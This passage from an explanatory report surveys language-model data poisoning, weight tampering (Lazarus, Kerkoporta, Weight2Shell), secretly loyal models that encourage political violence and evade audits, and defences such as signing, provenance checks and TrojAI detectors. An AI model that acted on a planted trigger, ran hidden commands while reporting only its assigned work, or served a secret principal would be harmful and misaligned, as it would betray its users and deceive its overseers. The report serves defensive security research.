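The gap is smaller when measured in tokens. Hu's documents averaged about 200 tokens and Souly's about 1,680, so Hu's main experiments used about 240 times as much poisoned text as Souly's gibberish attack. Hu's 2,500-document run used about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in models of up to 13 billion weights. Hu's attack may also need fewer than 500,000 documents. One 1.7-billion-weight model, trained on a smaller corpus with 50,000 poisoned documents, reached 20.8% with the rare string, while models of that size trained with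 500,000 averaged 4.0%.

Hu may have needed much of the half million for the backdoor to survive post-training and carry over to an unfamiliar format, rather than because harmful behaviours are harder to teach than harmless ones. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) used fine-tuning to teach another 4-billion-weight agent to upload the user's credentials once its system date reached a chosen year, a behaviour no simpler than downloading a script. Across 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but it often did from about 1,000. These examples came at the end of training, in the format the agent would use, and no clean training followed.

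Attackers need less poisoned data to corrupt fine-tuning, but outsiders have less access to the data because developers usually prepare it themselves or buy it from contractors. A small user who downloads somebody else's fine-tuned model has no such protection. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, added about 100 mislabelled examples to 1,000 synthetic security alerts and fine-tuned two models to sort them. Both models then dismissed every malicious alert from a user called Alice. After clean training, one model had dismissed 71% of Alice's alerts and the other 20%, so only the second is good evidence of the poison's effect.

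Attacking a leading developer would be much harder if what matters is the poisoned documents' share of the corpus rather than their number. If the number matters, 500,000 documents might be enough for a corpus of any size, whereas a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would need 50 million if the share matters. Souly's and Pallakonda's results both suggest that the number matters. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that the share matters for an attack that gives a model a general bias in favour of a person or country. The results may differ because ordinary text rarely mentions a strange trigger but often contradicts a general bias.

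### Planting a goal

None of these experiments planted anything like a goal. Hu and colleagues point out that their attack plants a fixed string, and that nobody knows whether poisoning could as durably plant a behaviour that adapts to context, such as adding a different subtle flaw to each program a coding agent edits. A model secretly loyal to a person or group (its principal) would need still more flexibility, because it would have to work out what served the principal's interests in situations the poisoned data never described.

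Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, consider the still harder case of poisoning a model so that it behaves maliciously, hides this during tests and tries to pass the behaviour on to its successor. They write that researchers have no way to measure how hard this would be, though people usually respond that it sounds hard. Nobody can yet predict the smallest amount of poison needed to produce a given behaviour. One reader of their post added that no amount of poison can make a model scheme if it isn't capable of scheming. Experiments on models with 4 billion weights therefore can't settle whether such an attack could work, and it might become possible only as models improve.

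An attacker may not need to plant a goal, though. Hu's fixed command, like the backdoor in October's LiteLLM release, would let the attacker decide later what to do, which would be enough for theft or sabotage on many machines at once. The attack would fail if the agent couldn't reach the attacker's address or if someone blocked the command, whereas a model with its own hidden goal could try another way to achieve it.

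### Are larger models more vulnerable?

In Hu's experiments, the attack succeeded more often on larger models with both triggers. The researchers suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Larger models also generally learn more from each example, which may be why Souly's 13-billion-weight models needed no more poison than the small ones, even though they were trained on much more clean text.

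Graf and colleagues found the reverse for a different kind of poison, text that favours one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They trained five models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on data containing a small amount of this text. Before post-training, the highest dose shifted all five models' preferences by a similar amount. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15%.

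As models got larger, vulnerability rose in one study, stayed level in another and fell in the third. All three results could be right, because the studies tested different behaviours. Post-training may not correct a backdoor whose trigger rarely appears, while a preference for one car maker over another may fade as a model learns to give balanced answers. For backdoors, which matter more here, the evidence suggests that larger models are no safer, but it doesn't show how much worse the problem gets in the largest ones. Kimi K2.5 has about 260 times as many weights as Hu's largest model, and no one has published a similar experiment near that scale.

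### Getting past the filters

Hu and colleagues added their documents to FineWeb after its makers had filtered it, whereas a real attacker would have to get poisoned documents through the filters. In its summary of the 250-document study, Anthropic says the main obstacle for attackers is access to the training data rather than the exact number of documents, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page could make it longer.

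Graf and colleagues measured this obstacle for comments that strangers leave on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. They then replaced real comments with poison in their own copies of these pages and ran the copies through the tools that produced Dolma 3, an open training collection. The poison survived the extraction of plain text 71.9% of the time. Filters for language, quality and other features then kept only 5.5% of the pages where it had survived. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance that poison aimed at a random page would reach the training data.

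At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. Placing 500,000 documents, the number in Hu's main experiments, would take about 385 million pages. An attacker could save a lot of effort by skipping pages without a comment section. About 4% of comments on the remaining pages would get through, so 250 documents would take roughly 6,300 comments and 500,000 would take 12.6 million. One person with a script could post 6,300 comments, but 12.6 million would be a very large spam campaign, with many chances for website owners to notice it.

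Even these estimates probably make the attack look easier than it would be. Graf's comments averaged 37.5 words, much shorter than the poisoned documents in the other two studies, so 250 of them might not have the same effect. The researchers posted nothing on real websites, many of which block automated comments. In one of their samples, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people post without an account. The researchers also tested only one set of filters, and the leading laboratories' private filters may be stricter or looser.

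Some ways of planting poison don't work at all. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots and found no text that an advertiser could have used, because browsers load advertisements separately from the page. Many developers also have a model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it, which can remove poison. When Graf and colleagues did this, random gibberish like that in Souly's attack survived in only 1.2% of documents, while claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Hu's documents state their message in readable prose, so they might survive more often than gibberish, but the attack also needs the trigger and the exact command to survive. In a test of poison meant to bypass safety training, the harmful content survived rewriting in 70% of documents, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%.

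A determined attacker could run websites instead of posting in comment sections. DFRLab's audit found that Common Crawl held 37 English-language articles from the Pravda network in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The network is a group of pro-Kremlin sites that publish propaganda in huge quantities, and DFRLab believes it almost certainly exists to influence language models. If 5.5% of the 40,000 articles passed a developer's filters, as in Graf's test, about 2,200 would remain, which is well over 250 but far below 500,000. The articles contain no known backdoor, and a developer who knows the network's addresses can exclude them all.

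A model doesn't necessarily learn the text that Common Crawl has archived. DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times, and the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. It could not do the same for articles from another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages. Common Crawl had archived pages from a Chinese operation without their text, which appeared only when a browser ran the site's code. An attacker would have to allow for such problems months in advance, without knowing which developers would use the text or how they would filter it. In its summary, Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model.

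### The DeepSeek R1 case

Policy discussions often treat poisoning of a deployed model as something that has already happened. *AI Integrity*, a report from the American think tank IAPS, states that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1" in 2025 by placing malicious text in public code repositories. R1 was then the best-known model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

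The original account, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), supports a weaker claim. Pliny had published a collection of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) for more than 25 models. Months later, a short request that named Pliny's work got R1 to drop its safeguards. This worked without a web connection, so Figueroa and Pliny concluded that R1 must have learned the jailbreaks from the public collection during training.

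The collection was quite plausibly in R1's training data, since developers commonly train on public code repositories. If the model really had no web access, it must have learned whatever it knew about Pliny in training. But knowing about a famous jailbreaker doesn't show that the model has a backdoor. The account includes no evidence from DeepSeek's training data and no comparison with a model that had never seen the collection.

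R1 was also easy to jailbreak by other means. Researchers claimed a 100% success rate (Dyos, 2025, *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*). With safeguards this weak, a request might have got past them because of its wording, regardless of what R1's training data contained about Pliny.

Pliny used a similar trick on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max around the same time, and some observers called that poisoning too. Qwen had a search tool in that case. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, told The Stack that it was indirect prompt injection, meaning that the model had found Pliny's instructions online while answering and followed them. He added that the same material could become data poisoning if a model trained on it.

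Figueroa and Pliny could have tested their explanation by giving R1 the same request with an invented name in place of Pliny's and comparing how often each version worked. They report no such test, so the case shows at most that public text may have helped people get past one model's weak safeguards.

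## Tampered weights and secret loyalties

Planting text on the web works only if a developer collects it, the filters let it through and later training doesn't erase its effect. An attacker who can edit a finished model, or who runs the last stages of its training, avoids these problems and can check that the backdoor works before anyone else uses the model. But this attacker needs to control a copy of the weights that other people will run.

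### Who can change the weights

The easiest way to distribute tampered weights is to alter a public model and publish it under a new name. Zeng, Severi and colleagues point out in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) that people who run agents on their own hardware often use a compressed, fine-tuned or merged version from a public library instead of the developer's original. Anyone with a free account can upload one. In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited the open model GPT-J-6B to state one chosen falsehood, put it on Hugging Face and showed that it still scored normally on standard benchmarks. An attacker who uses this method can't choose who downloads the model, and many of those who do may have little worth attacking.

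To reach a large developer's customers, the attacker has to change the weights that the developer itself serves. An employee with write access to the stored weights could do that. An outsider could also do it by getting in through a stolen account, a development pipeline or a storage system (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Cursor used one such storage system, a shared bucket, for its weight updates. As with October's LiteLLM release, a digital signature wouldn't help if the tampering came before the signing.

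Safe file formats and malware scanners don't help either, since they deal only with code that runs when a file loads. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) argues that nothing can distinguish a backdoor in the weights from any other ability until the trigger appears. But a Microsoft study published a month later showed that at least one kind of tampering can be detected before then.

### Lazarus

In the study, Zeng and colleagues present an attack called Lazarus. A language model processes text in layers that contain thousands of small units called neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the text by making some next tokens more likely and others less likely. Many neurons hardly matter. The last layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an 8-billion-weight model from NVIDIA, has more than 12,000 neurons, and the researchers could switch off 128 of them with almost no effect on the model's predictions.

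Lazarus repurposes a few of these idle neurons. One responds when the trigger is present and pushes the model towards the first token of the attacker's command. Another responds once that token is in place and pushes the model towards the next, and so on, so a seven-token command takes about seven neurons. The trigger can be ordinary text, such as a date, a project's name in the user's request or the name of a server that the agent comes across while working. As in Hu's experiments, a very short command can download and run a script of any length, so the damage depends on the agent's permissions and not on the size of the edit.

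The attacker only has to run the model on some examples and adjust the chosen neurons, without retraining it. On the NVIDIA model, Zeng and colleagues edited seven neurons using 23 examples. The edited model then produced the whole command in at least 98.8% of tests with the trigger and in none of more than 2,000 tests without it. Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from Alibaba, was harder to control. The success rate was 51.0% with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400.

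These rates come from recorded sessions, in which the researchers checked whether the model's predictions after the trigger matched the command. In the main tests, that command only printed a harmless message. They say that letting the edited model act freely would help show whether the results extend to complete attacks. The attack also depends on the agent program, since each program expects commands in its own format. When the team made a single edit to Qwen to cover many formats, the edited model predicted the exact action in 26% of tests with one program from its training examples, 75% with another, and 40% with a program that was new to it.

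Without the trigger, the edited models behaved almost normally. Qwen completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks before the edit and 37 after it, but it attempted each task only once, so the difference could be due to chance. Its average scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems fell by at most about four percentage points. A user who saw only the edited model's scores would have no reason to suspect tampering.

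Zeng and colleagues report that Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5, autonomously discovered the central idea in February 2026. The researchers then spent months formalising the method, testing it and developing defences. Pogorelec reported that Microsoft had not seen any attacker use the technique. However, an attacker could now also get help from an AI agent to develop something similar.

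### Finding the edited neurons

AI agents can also look for the edits. Zeng and colleagues gave agents 114 edited models and 103 clean ones, one at a time, with a two-hour limit and no original to compare them with. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited models and wrongly flagged only one clean model, but it reached no verdict on any of the other models. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly cleared 93% of the clean models but wrongly cleared 41% of the edited ones.

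The team then built a statistical test, based partly on the signs the AI auditors had relied on. It caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. A company checking the one model it plans to use could tolerate that false alarm rate, but the same rate across Hugging Face's 3.27 million public repositories would mean more than 300,000 false alarms. The edited models were all made with Lazarus from three originals, so the test might miss other kinds of edits.

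Comparing a suspect model with its original is more reliable. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while Lazarus makes large changes to a few neurons, and those changes stand out in a comparison. Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, as saying that reliable detection requires the original weights, so provenance matters, and that no scan can prove a model safe.

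Someone who downloads a modified version of Qwen can compare its weights with the original weights, because Alibaba publishes them. A customer who uses a model through a company's website never receives the weights, so they can't check them this way. The developer could, but only with a copy saved before the tampering. If an insider altered the weights before anyone saved a trusted copy, the developer would have nothing to compare them with.

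### Backdoors from fine-tuning

An attacker can plant a backdoor less conspicuously by fine-tuning the model. Fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model even when it is benign, so comparing the model with the original would probably not single out the backdoor.

Two days after Microsoft announced Lazarus, the company's security researchers warned in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can each lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study of such an attack.

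In *Kerkoporta*, the attacker fine-tunes a public model on coding sessions, some of them poisoned, and publishes it as an improved version. The trigger reaches the model in a tool's output, for example when the agent searches a project's files. The model then takes a malicious action the attacker chose in advance. It might destroy the user's files, which would end the task, or install a program in the background while finishing the job and reporting only the work it was asked to do.

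Syros and colleagues tested the attack with two models, three agent programs and three malicious actions, and it succeeded up to 96.2% of the time. They could make the backdoor work across agent programs or restrict it to one. Restricting it would let an attacker target the users of a particular product.

The fine-tuning made the models worse at programming, which might have put users off. The researchers therefore added a round of reinforcement learning, which restored most or all of the lost ability and left the backdoor in place. Some of the tampered models scored higher than the clean originals, so a user who chose by benchmark scores would have preferred them. Other studies also found that later training often leaves backdoors intact. Hu's survived clean post-training, and Microsoft cites earlier work in which Anthropic failed to remove a backdoor with a range of safety training methods.

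However, the attack almost never succeeded unless the poisoned examples also taught the model to mention the trigger in its written reasoning. A person or program that read the reasoning would therefore have a good chance of noticing the attack.

Syros and colleagues also assumed that the attacker controls the whole fine-tuning process, so their results are better evidence about poisoned checkpoints than about poisoned datasets. Someone who only poisons a dataset can't choose how a developer trains on it or add a round of reinforcement learning, though many developers would add one themselves, as Cursor did with Composer 2.

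### Weight2Shell

A tester can also miss a backdoor if it activates only on hardware the tester doesn't use. In November 2026 the security company CertiK demonstrated this with a technique called Weight2Shell (The Hacker News, *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware*, 2026). CertiK loaded the same Qwen weights on a MacBook and on a server with an NVIDIA chip, and typed the same greeting into both. The server replied politely, but the MacBook opened its Calculator program.

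The difference arose because the Mac rounded certain extremely small numbers to zero and the server did not. CertiK had trained the model so that its behaviour depended on this. Checking the file's fingerprint would not expose the backdoor, because both machines had the same file. A company that tested such a model only on its servers before installing it on employees' laptops could miss the backdoor, though testing on the laptops too would give it a chance of finding it.

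Before CertiK's demonstration, *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) had shown how to make models give conflicting answers to a selected input on different chips, with success rates above 90% and no effect on their general performance. *FloatDoor* (2026) extended the approach to models that generate text. CertiK's demonstration went further by making an agent take an action, but the agent only opened a calculator, which falls well short of a working attack.

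### From a fixed action to a loyalty

Lazarus, Kerkoporta and Weight2Shell all plant an action the attacker picked in advance. A model with a secret loyalty instead has a trained disposition to covertly advance one principal's interests while appearing to work normally.

Secret loyalties vary in how broad their activating conditions are and how freely the model chooses its actions. A model might serve its principal only after reading a password, or it might look for opportunities in every task. It might always take the same action, such as adding the same flaw to any program it writes, or it might choose whatever it judges would help. Lazarus is narrow in both respects. A model could also have a narrow condition but a free choice of actions, if it waited for a password and then did whatever would most help the person who typed it. The most dangerous kind would have broad conditions and free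 choice, because it could benefit its principal in situations that nobody foresaw during training.

According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the main difference is that a standard backdoor specifies a behaviour, while a secret loyalty specifies a goal. A model with a fixed backdoor only has to connect a trigger with a response. A model with a broad loyalty has to identify its principal and what the principal wants, recognise when it could help, judge whether anyone would notice, and decide what to do.

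Because of this difference, some methods of finding backdoors may fail on a broad loyalty. They look for a small change to the input that reliably forces a particular output, and no single input sets off a broad loyalty. But an auditor could work through a list of suspects, since only a limited number of governments, companies and powerful people could plausibly be the principal, whereas a trigger could be almost any text. Each check would take a lot of work, because the auditor would have to compare how the model treats the suspect and similar parties in many situations.

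A secretly loyal model might also be detected without doing anything harmful. If it considers helping its principal but decides the risk is too high, that deliberation could leave traces in its written reasoning or internal activity. An attacker could make detection much less likely by adding a password, because the model might not think about its principal until it read the password.

### A model loyal to one politician

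*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes the first models built to study secret loyalties. Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned three versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights, to favour one real politician, whom they don't name. If a user expressed extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the model was meant to encourage the user, even towards violence or sabotage. Otherwise, it was meant to behave like an ordinary assistant.

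The training set contained 60,237 artificial conversations of three kinds. When an extreme user supported the chosen politician, the model encouraged them. When the user supported that politician but was not extreme, or was extreme but supported somebody else, the model refused to help with anything harmful. The researchers also penalised changes in how the model answered ordinary questions.

They tested each model on new conversations written by an AI model that had not written any of the training data. Each test included 200 conversations that should activate the loyalty, 200 in which the user was not extreme, and 100 in which the user supported another politician.

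| Model | Loyalty activated when it should | Stayed inactive when the user was not extreme | Stayed inactive for other politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 7 billion weights | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 32 billion weights | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 7 billion weights, no examples of refusal | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% |

The last row shows that without the examples of refusal, the model also encouraged extreme supporters of other politicians, especially politicians whose politics resembled the principal's. It seems to have learned loyalty to a type of politician instead of one person. An AI judge classified the conversations and agreed with the researchers' labels in 45 of 50 cases. All five errors were false reports of loyal behaviour, so the true activation rates are probably slightly lower than those in the table.

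### What the auditors missed

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models as an outsider would, by reading their output without examining the weights. They used five fixed tests, in one of which they asked the model about its loyalties. In others, they gave it the beginning of a confession to complete, or had it write both sides of a conversation. They collected 30 answers per model on each test at each level of auditor knowledge. They also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds its own conversations with a model, to run 20 audits per model at each level.

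| What the auditor knew | Detection by the fixed tests | Result of the automated audits |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No loyal behaviour seen |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | No loyal behaviour seen |
| The activating conditions, but not the principal | 0% | No loyal behaviour seen |
| The principal, but not the activating conditions | 0% to 17% | Little different from untrained models |
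| Both | 18% (7-billion-weight model) | Loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits |

A test with only 30 answers could easily produce zero even if the true rate were several per cent. But the three main models gave 1,350 answers to auditors who didn't know the principal, and none revealed the loyalty. Even when the auditors knew the principal, only 21 of 450 answers revealed it. The highest rate in any test on any of the three models was the 17% from asking the 7-billion-weight model directly.

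The tests may have failed because asking about a loyalty doesn't create the conditions that activate it. The training conversations taught the models to respond to a certain kind of user, not to describe their own motives. An auditor who knew the conditions but not the politician could imitate an angry extremist, but would still have to guess which politician to support.

Even with full information, the audits didn't settle whether a model was loyal. The 1.5-billion-weight model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of its automated audits before it was trained to be loyal, and in fewer afterwards, because a weak model may go along with an extreme request from anyone. To tell loyalty from poor safety training, the researchers repeated the audit of the 7-billion-weight model with four other politicians. The model scored higher for its real principal on three of Petri's four measures. An auditor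 could repeat this comparison for a list of suspects, but Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search too expensive even for a moderately long list, because every combination of principal and activating conditions needs its own set of audits.

### What the training data gave away

The poisoned conversations were much easier to find than the loyalty. The researchers mixed them with ordinary ones, at 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the training data, and trained a 7-billion-weight model on each mixture. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, rate 100 random conversations from each mixture for how concerning they were. Of the conversations with the highest rating, five of seven were poisoned in the 12.5% mixture, three of five in the 6.25% mixture, and one of three in the 3.125% mixture.

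These are small numbers, but one flagged conversation encouraging political violence would be enough to start an investigation. The two false alarms in each sample of 100 would be a bigger nuisance in practice, since the same rate would produce 20,000 in a million conversations. The poison was also unusually blatant. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* reports that *Phantom Transfer*, the study of general bias towards a person or country, made models favour the United Kingdom using training data from which the researchers had removed every overt reference to the country. A favourable attitude is much simpler than a loyalty, but the result shows that harmful training data doesn't always look harmful.

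Checking the data also requires access to it, which someone who downloads a finished model from a stranger usually lacks. Without it, they would have to rely on the kinds of audit that found almost nothing.

Reducing the share of poisoned examples did little to weaken the loyalty. From the highest share to the lowest, the loyalty activated in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of the conversations where it should have, and the differences could be due to chance. The researchers kept the model's total exposures to poisoned examples at about 48,000 and reduced their share by adding ordinary conversations. The result therefore fits Souly's finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but it doesn't show that a few examples are enough to create a loyalty.

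Lamerton and Roger's comparison with a simple backdoor suggests that a secret loyalty needs a lot of training data. They used the same training method to teach the 7-billion-weight model to declare its love for the politician whenever it read a particular sentence about a sunset. This backdoor worked every time after 896 examples, while the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 to reach around 70%.

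The gap is smaller for an attacker who cares about secrecy. At around 1,000 examples, the simple backdoor also activated in 21% of conversations without the trigger, which would soon have exposed it. That rate didn't fall to 1% until 16,000 examples, so a backdoor unlikely to be noticed took about a quarter as many examples as the loyalty, compared with a sixtieth for the conspicuous one.

### How far this is from a strategic agent

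The loyalty in these experiments was broader than a fixed backdoor, because the models recognised a type of user in many different conversations and wrote their own replies. But they showed only one kind of behaviour, and not always reliably. In the automated audits, the three models trained on diluted poison showed the loyalty in only 3 of 300 conversations, though it activated in more than half of the researchers' own test conversations. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker with better data could make the behaviour more reliable.

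They also tested only what an auditor can learn from a model's output. Methods that examine the model's internal activity have detected simpler backdoors and might have found this loyalty too.

Nobody has publicly demonstrated a model that pursues a principal's interests strategically over a long period. Lamerton and Roger's models didn't have to wait for a good opportunity, weigh the risk of discovery or carry out a plan in several steps. They also didn't have to pass their loyalty on to a successor, which an attacker would probably need them to do to influence future systems.

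The amount of data needed to instill such a loyalty is unknown. If a narrow one takes tens of thousands of examples, a broad one might take many more, which would give defenders more chances to find the poisoned data. But *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* notes that models sometimes pick up surprisingly broad goals from limited data. More capable models might also need fewer examples, since they have already learned a good deal about any prominent principal and are better at planning. The loyalty activated equally often in the smallest and largest of Lamerton and Roger's three models, but all were trained on the same 60,000 conversations, so the experiment couldn't show whether the largest needed fewer.

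## Whether tampering can be found, and how far ordinary software defences help

A security engineer could reasonably argue that companies already know how to stop most supply chain attacks and only need to apply what they know. The standard measures are signed releases, component inventories, reproducible builds, limited permissions, isolation and rollback. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends much of this for AI, including that developers sign every checkpoint and verify it before the next stage of training, pin each dependency to an exact version with a known fingerprint, and restrict and log access to stored weights.

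### What each measure would have stopped

Each of these measures would have stopped or limited some of the attacks described so far, and each would have missed others. (A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it from the same source code gets exactly the same file.)

| Measure | An attack it would have stopped or limited | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Signed releases | LiteLLM in March, when the attackers uploaded files without using the release pipeline | LiteLLM in October, when the pipeline itself signed the malicious release |
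| Inventories with exact versions and fingerprints | The false torchtriton package that displaced PyTorch's own | A backdoored model that the user chose on purpose |
| Reproducible builds | LiteLLM in October, since a rebuild from the real source code would not have matched | Any backdoor in a model's weights |
| Limited permissions | LiteLLM in October, since the stolen token would not have carried an owner's powers | Theft of keys that the corrupted program needs for its normal work |
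| Isolation | Hu's download command, if the agent could not reach the attacker's address | A model that does harm through its ordinary answers, for instance by writing flawed code |
| Rollback | Either LiteLLM attack, by restoring the previous version | Passwords that the attackers had already copied |

How much ordinary software defences help depends largely on how a company applies them. A signature protects only users who check it, and only while the attacker lacks the signing key. In March the malicious scanner could read the credentials in LiteLLM's pipeline, so it could have taken a signing key stored there. Checking the scanner's fingerprint would have helped LiteLLM, but requesting a fixed version by its label would not have, because the attackers had moved the labels to their own release. The October release was public for about an hour and three quarters, so comparing it with a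 rebuild would have protected only customers who waited for the result before installing.

Limited permissions and isolation work even if nobody knows that a component is corrupt. IAPS includes a similar idea, AI control, among its four layers of defence, alongside securing the infrastructure, auditing the training data and auditing the finished model. AI control assumes that nobody may ever be certain a model is clean, and uses real-time monitoring to block harmful actions. But tight limits make agents less useful, because companies buy them to browse, install software and send messages. A backdoor can use any permission granted for these tasks.

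The case for ordinary software defences is strong for malicious code, which accounts for nearly all the real attacks so far, but much weaker for a model that learned its bad behaviour in training.

### A valid signature on a backdoored model

Suppose a company trains a model for 60 days and signs it on the last day. The company's software computes a fingerprint of the weights file and signs that fingerprint with a secret key. A customer's software recomputes the fingerprint and uses the company's public key to check it against the signature. If someone changes a single weight on day 61, the fingerprints differ and the check fails.

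Suppose an attacker slipped poisoned conversations into the training data on day 40. The model would learn the backdoor before the company had a finished file to sign. The customer's check would still succeed, because the file is exactly the one the company signed. Signing a checkpoint every day would detect a stored file being swapped overnight, but not the poisoned conversations, because they changed the weights through training, as all the other data did.

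With ordinary software, a reproducible build can catch tampering that happens before signing. Cesarano and Monperrus call the lack of an equivalent for trained models the verifiability gap. Training gives different weights each time because processors finish their work in varying order, and rounding makes a long sum depend on the order of its terms. Millions of training steps compound these small differences. If an outsider repeated the company's training on clean machines, the fingerprints of the two models would differ whether or not anyone had tampered with the original.

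Companies can also sign a record of each step that produced a file, using standards such as SLSA and in-toto. But the customer has to trust the system that wrote the record, because an attacker who controls the training cluster can produce a backdoored checkpoint with a valid record.

Cesarano and Monperrus suggest shrinking the part of model development that nobody can check. Cleaning data, converting file formats and compressing a finished model can all be made to give identical results each time, so an outsider could verify those steps by repeating them. That would leave only the training itself. For that, they mention special hardware that produces a verifiable record of what it ran, and statistical checks on whether a repeated run gives a sufficiently similar model. Neither exists yet at the scale of the largest training runs. A statistical check might also miss a backdoor, since many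 backdoored models in recent experiments performed about as well as clean ones.

### Rolling back, noticing and tracing

The same two researchers describe three more gaps, which mostly affect how quickly a company could respond to tampering.

No file records which versions of an AI system's parts work together, which makes rollback harder. Prompts, filters and add-on weights usually suit one particular checkpoint, so a company that restores an older checkpoint may find that they stop working properly. Customers of a hosted model have even less control, because the provider can change the model without changing its name, and customers who never had the weights can't reinstall the earlier version. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4 answered questions about prime numbers correctly 84% of the time, but only 51% of the time three months later.

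The observability gap makes tampering harder to notice. McMahon found the March malware because it crashed a computer, but an altered model keeps giving plausible answers. Cesarano and Monperrus imagine a system whose answers get worse over two weeks in which its search index, output filter and prompt all change. The usual dashboards show normal speeds and error rates, and nobody can tell which change was responsible. They propose labelling every answer with the exact version of each component that produced it, and watching for statistical shifts.

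The Coalition for Secure AI suggests recording which system functions a model's software normally calls, so that an unexpected network connection stands out. This could expose a backdoor that downloads a script, but statistical monitoring would be much less likely to expose a backdoor that activates a few times a year.

The traceability gap makes it hard to find everyone affected. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the collection where feasible, but no software linked the collection to the models derived from it, so nobody could produce a full list. Researchers who found a backdoor in a popular base model would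 have the same problem tracing its fine-tuned, merged and compressed copies.

### What the TrojAI programme found

If nobody can verify how a model was trained, defenders have to look for signs of tampering in the model itself. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began funding work on this in 2020 through its TrojAI programme. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes tests on 19,264 models, about half of which contained backdoors.

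Research teams received some of the models for practice, then submitted their detectors as sealed programs. NIST, a US standards agency, ran these offline on models the teams had never seen. Most detectors used one of two approaches. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, is fast but became much less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion searches for an input that reliably forces a particular output. It needs far more computing but was arguably the programme's most successful approach.

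The table shows the best trigger-inversion results from three teams. Each score is the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

| Type of model | Best score in each round | Models in each test set |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 0.86 to 0.93 | 100 to 288 |
| Object detectors | 0.96 and 0.93 | 144 and 185 |
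| Text tasks, such as judging sentiment | 0.92 to 0.95 | 360 to 504 |
| Agents in simple grid worlds | 1.00 in both | 238 and 296 |
| Cybersecurity tools | 0.99 and 0.71 | 120 and 48 |
| Large language models | 1.00 | 12 |

The perfect score for language models is less impressive than it looks, because the test set had only 12 models and each backdoor linked a fixed phrase to a fixed reply. These phrases appeared so often in training that the models tended to repeat them. Given "mercury", one model would continue with "laboratory thermometer", completing its own trigger. The organisers later made subtler backdoors, including one that taught a model to answer the user's question properly and then advertise an invented product. The model wrote a new advertisement to suit each question, so a detector could not search for one fixed output.

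Reese and colleagues also report on BAIT, a detector from researchers at Purdue and the University of Massachusetts. In a separate evaluation with many more language models, BAIT averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. However, the backdoors in this evaluation also produced fixed text.

Unreliable backdoors were sometimes much harder to find. Four detectors had scored 1.00 on the original language models, whose backdoors all worked more than 95% of the time. When the organisers tried these detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, however, less reliable backdoors had lowered the typical score by less than 0.05. The language-model result is worrying because many backdoors in recent experiments, including Lamerton and Roger's secret loyalty, work much less than 95%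 of the time.

Detectors also raised false alarms because clean models can have weaknesses that resemble backdoors. If most of the cows in a model's training images are on grass, the model may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. Detectors built for one kind of model often failed on another until their makers did much more work. Even within image classification, several detectors that did well in one round did poorly on models from other rounds.

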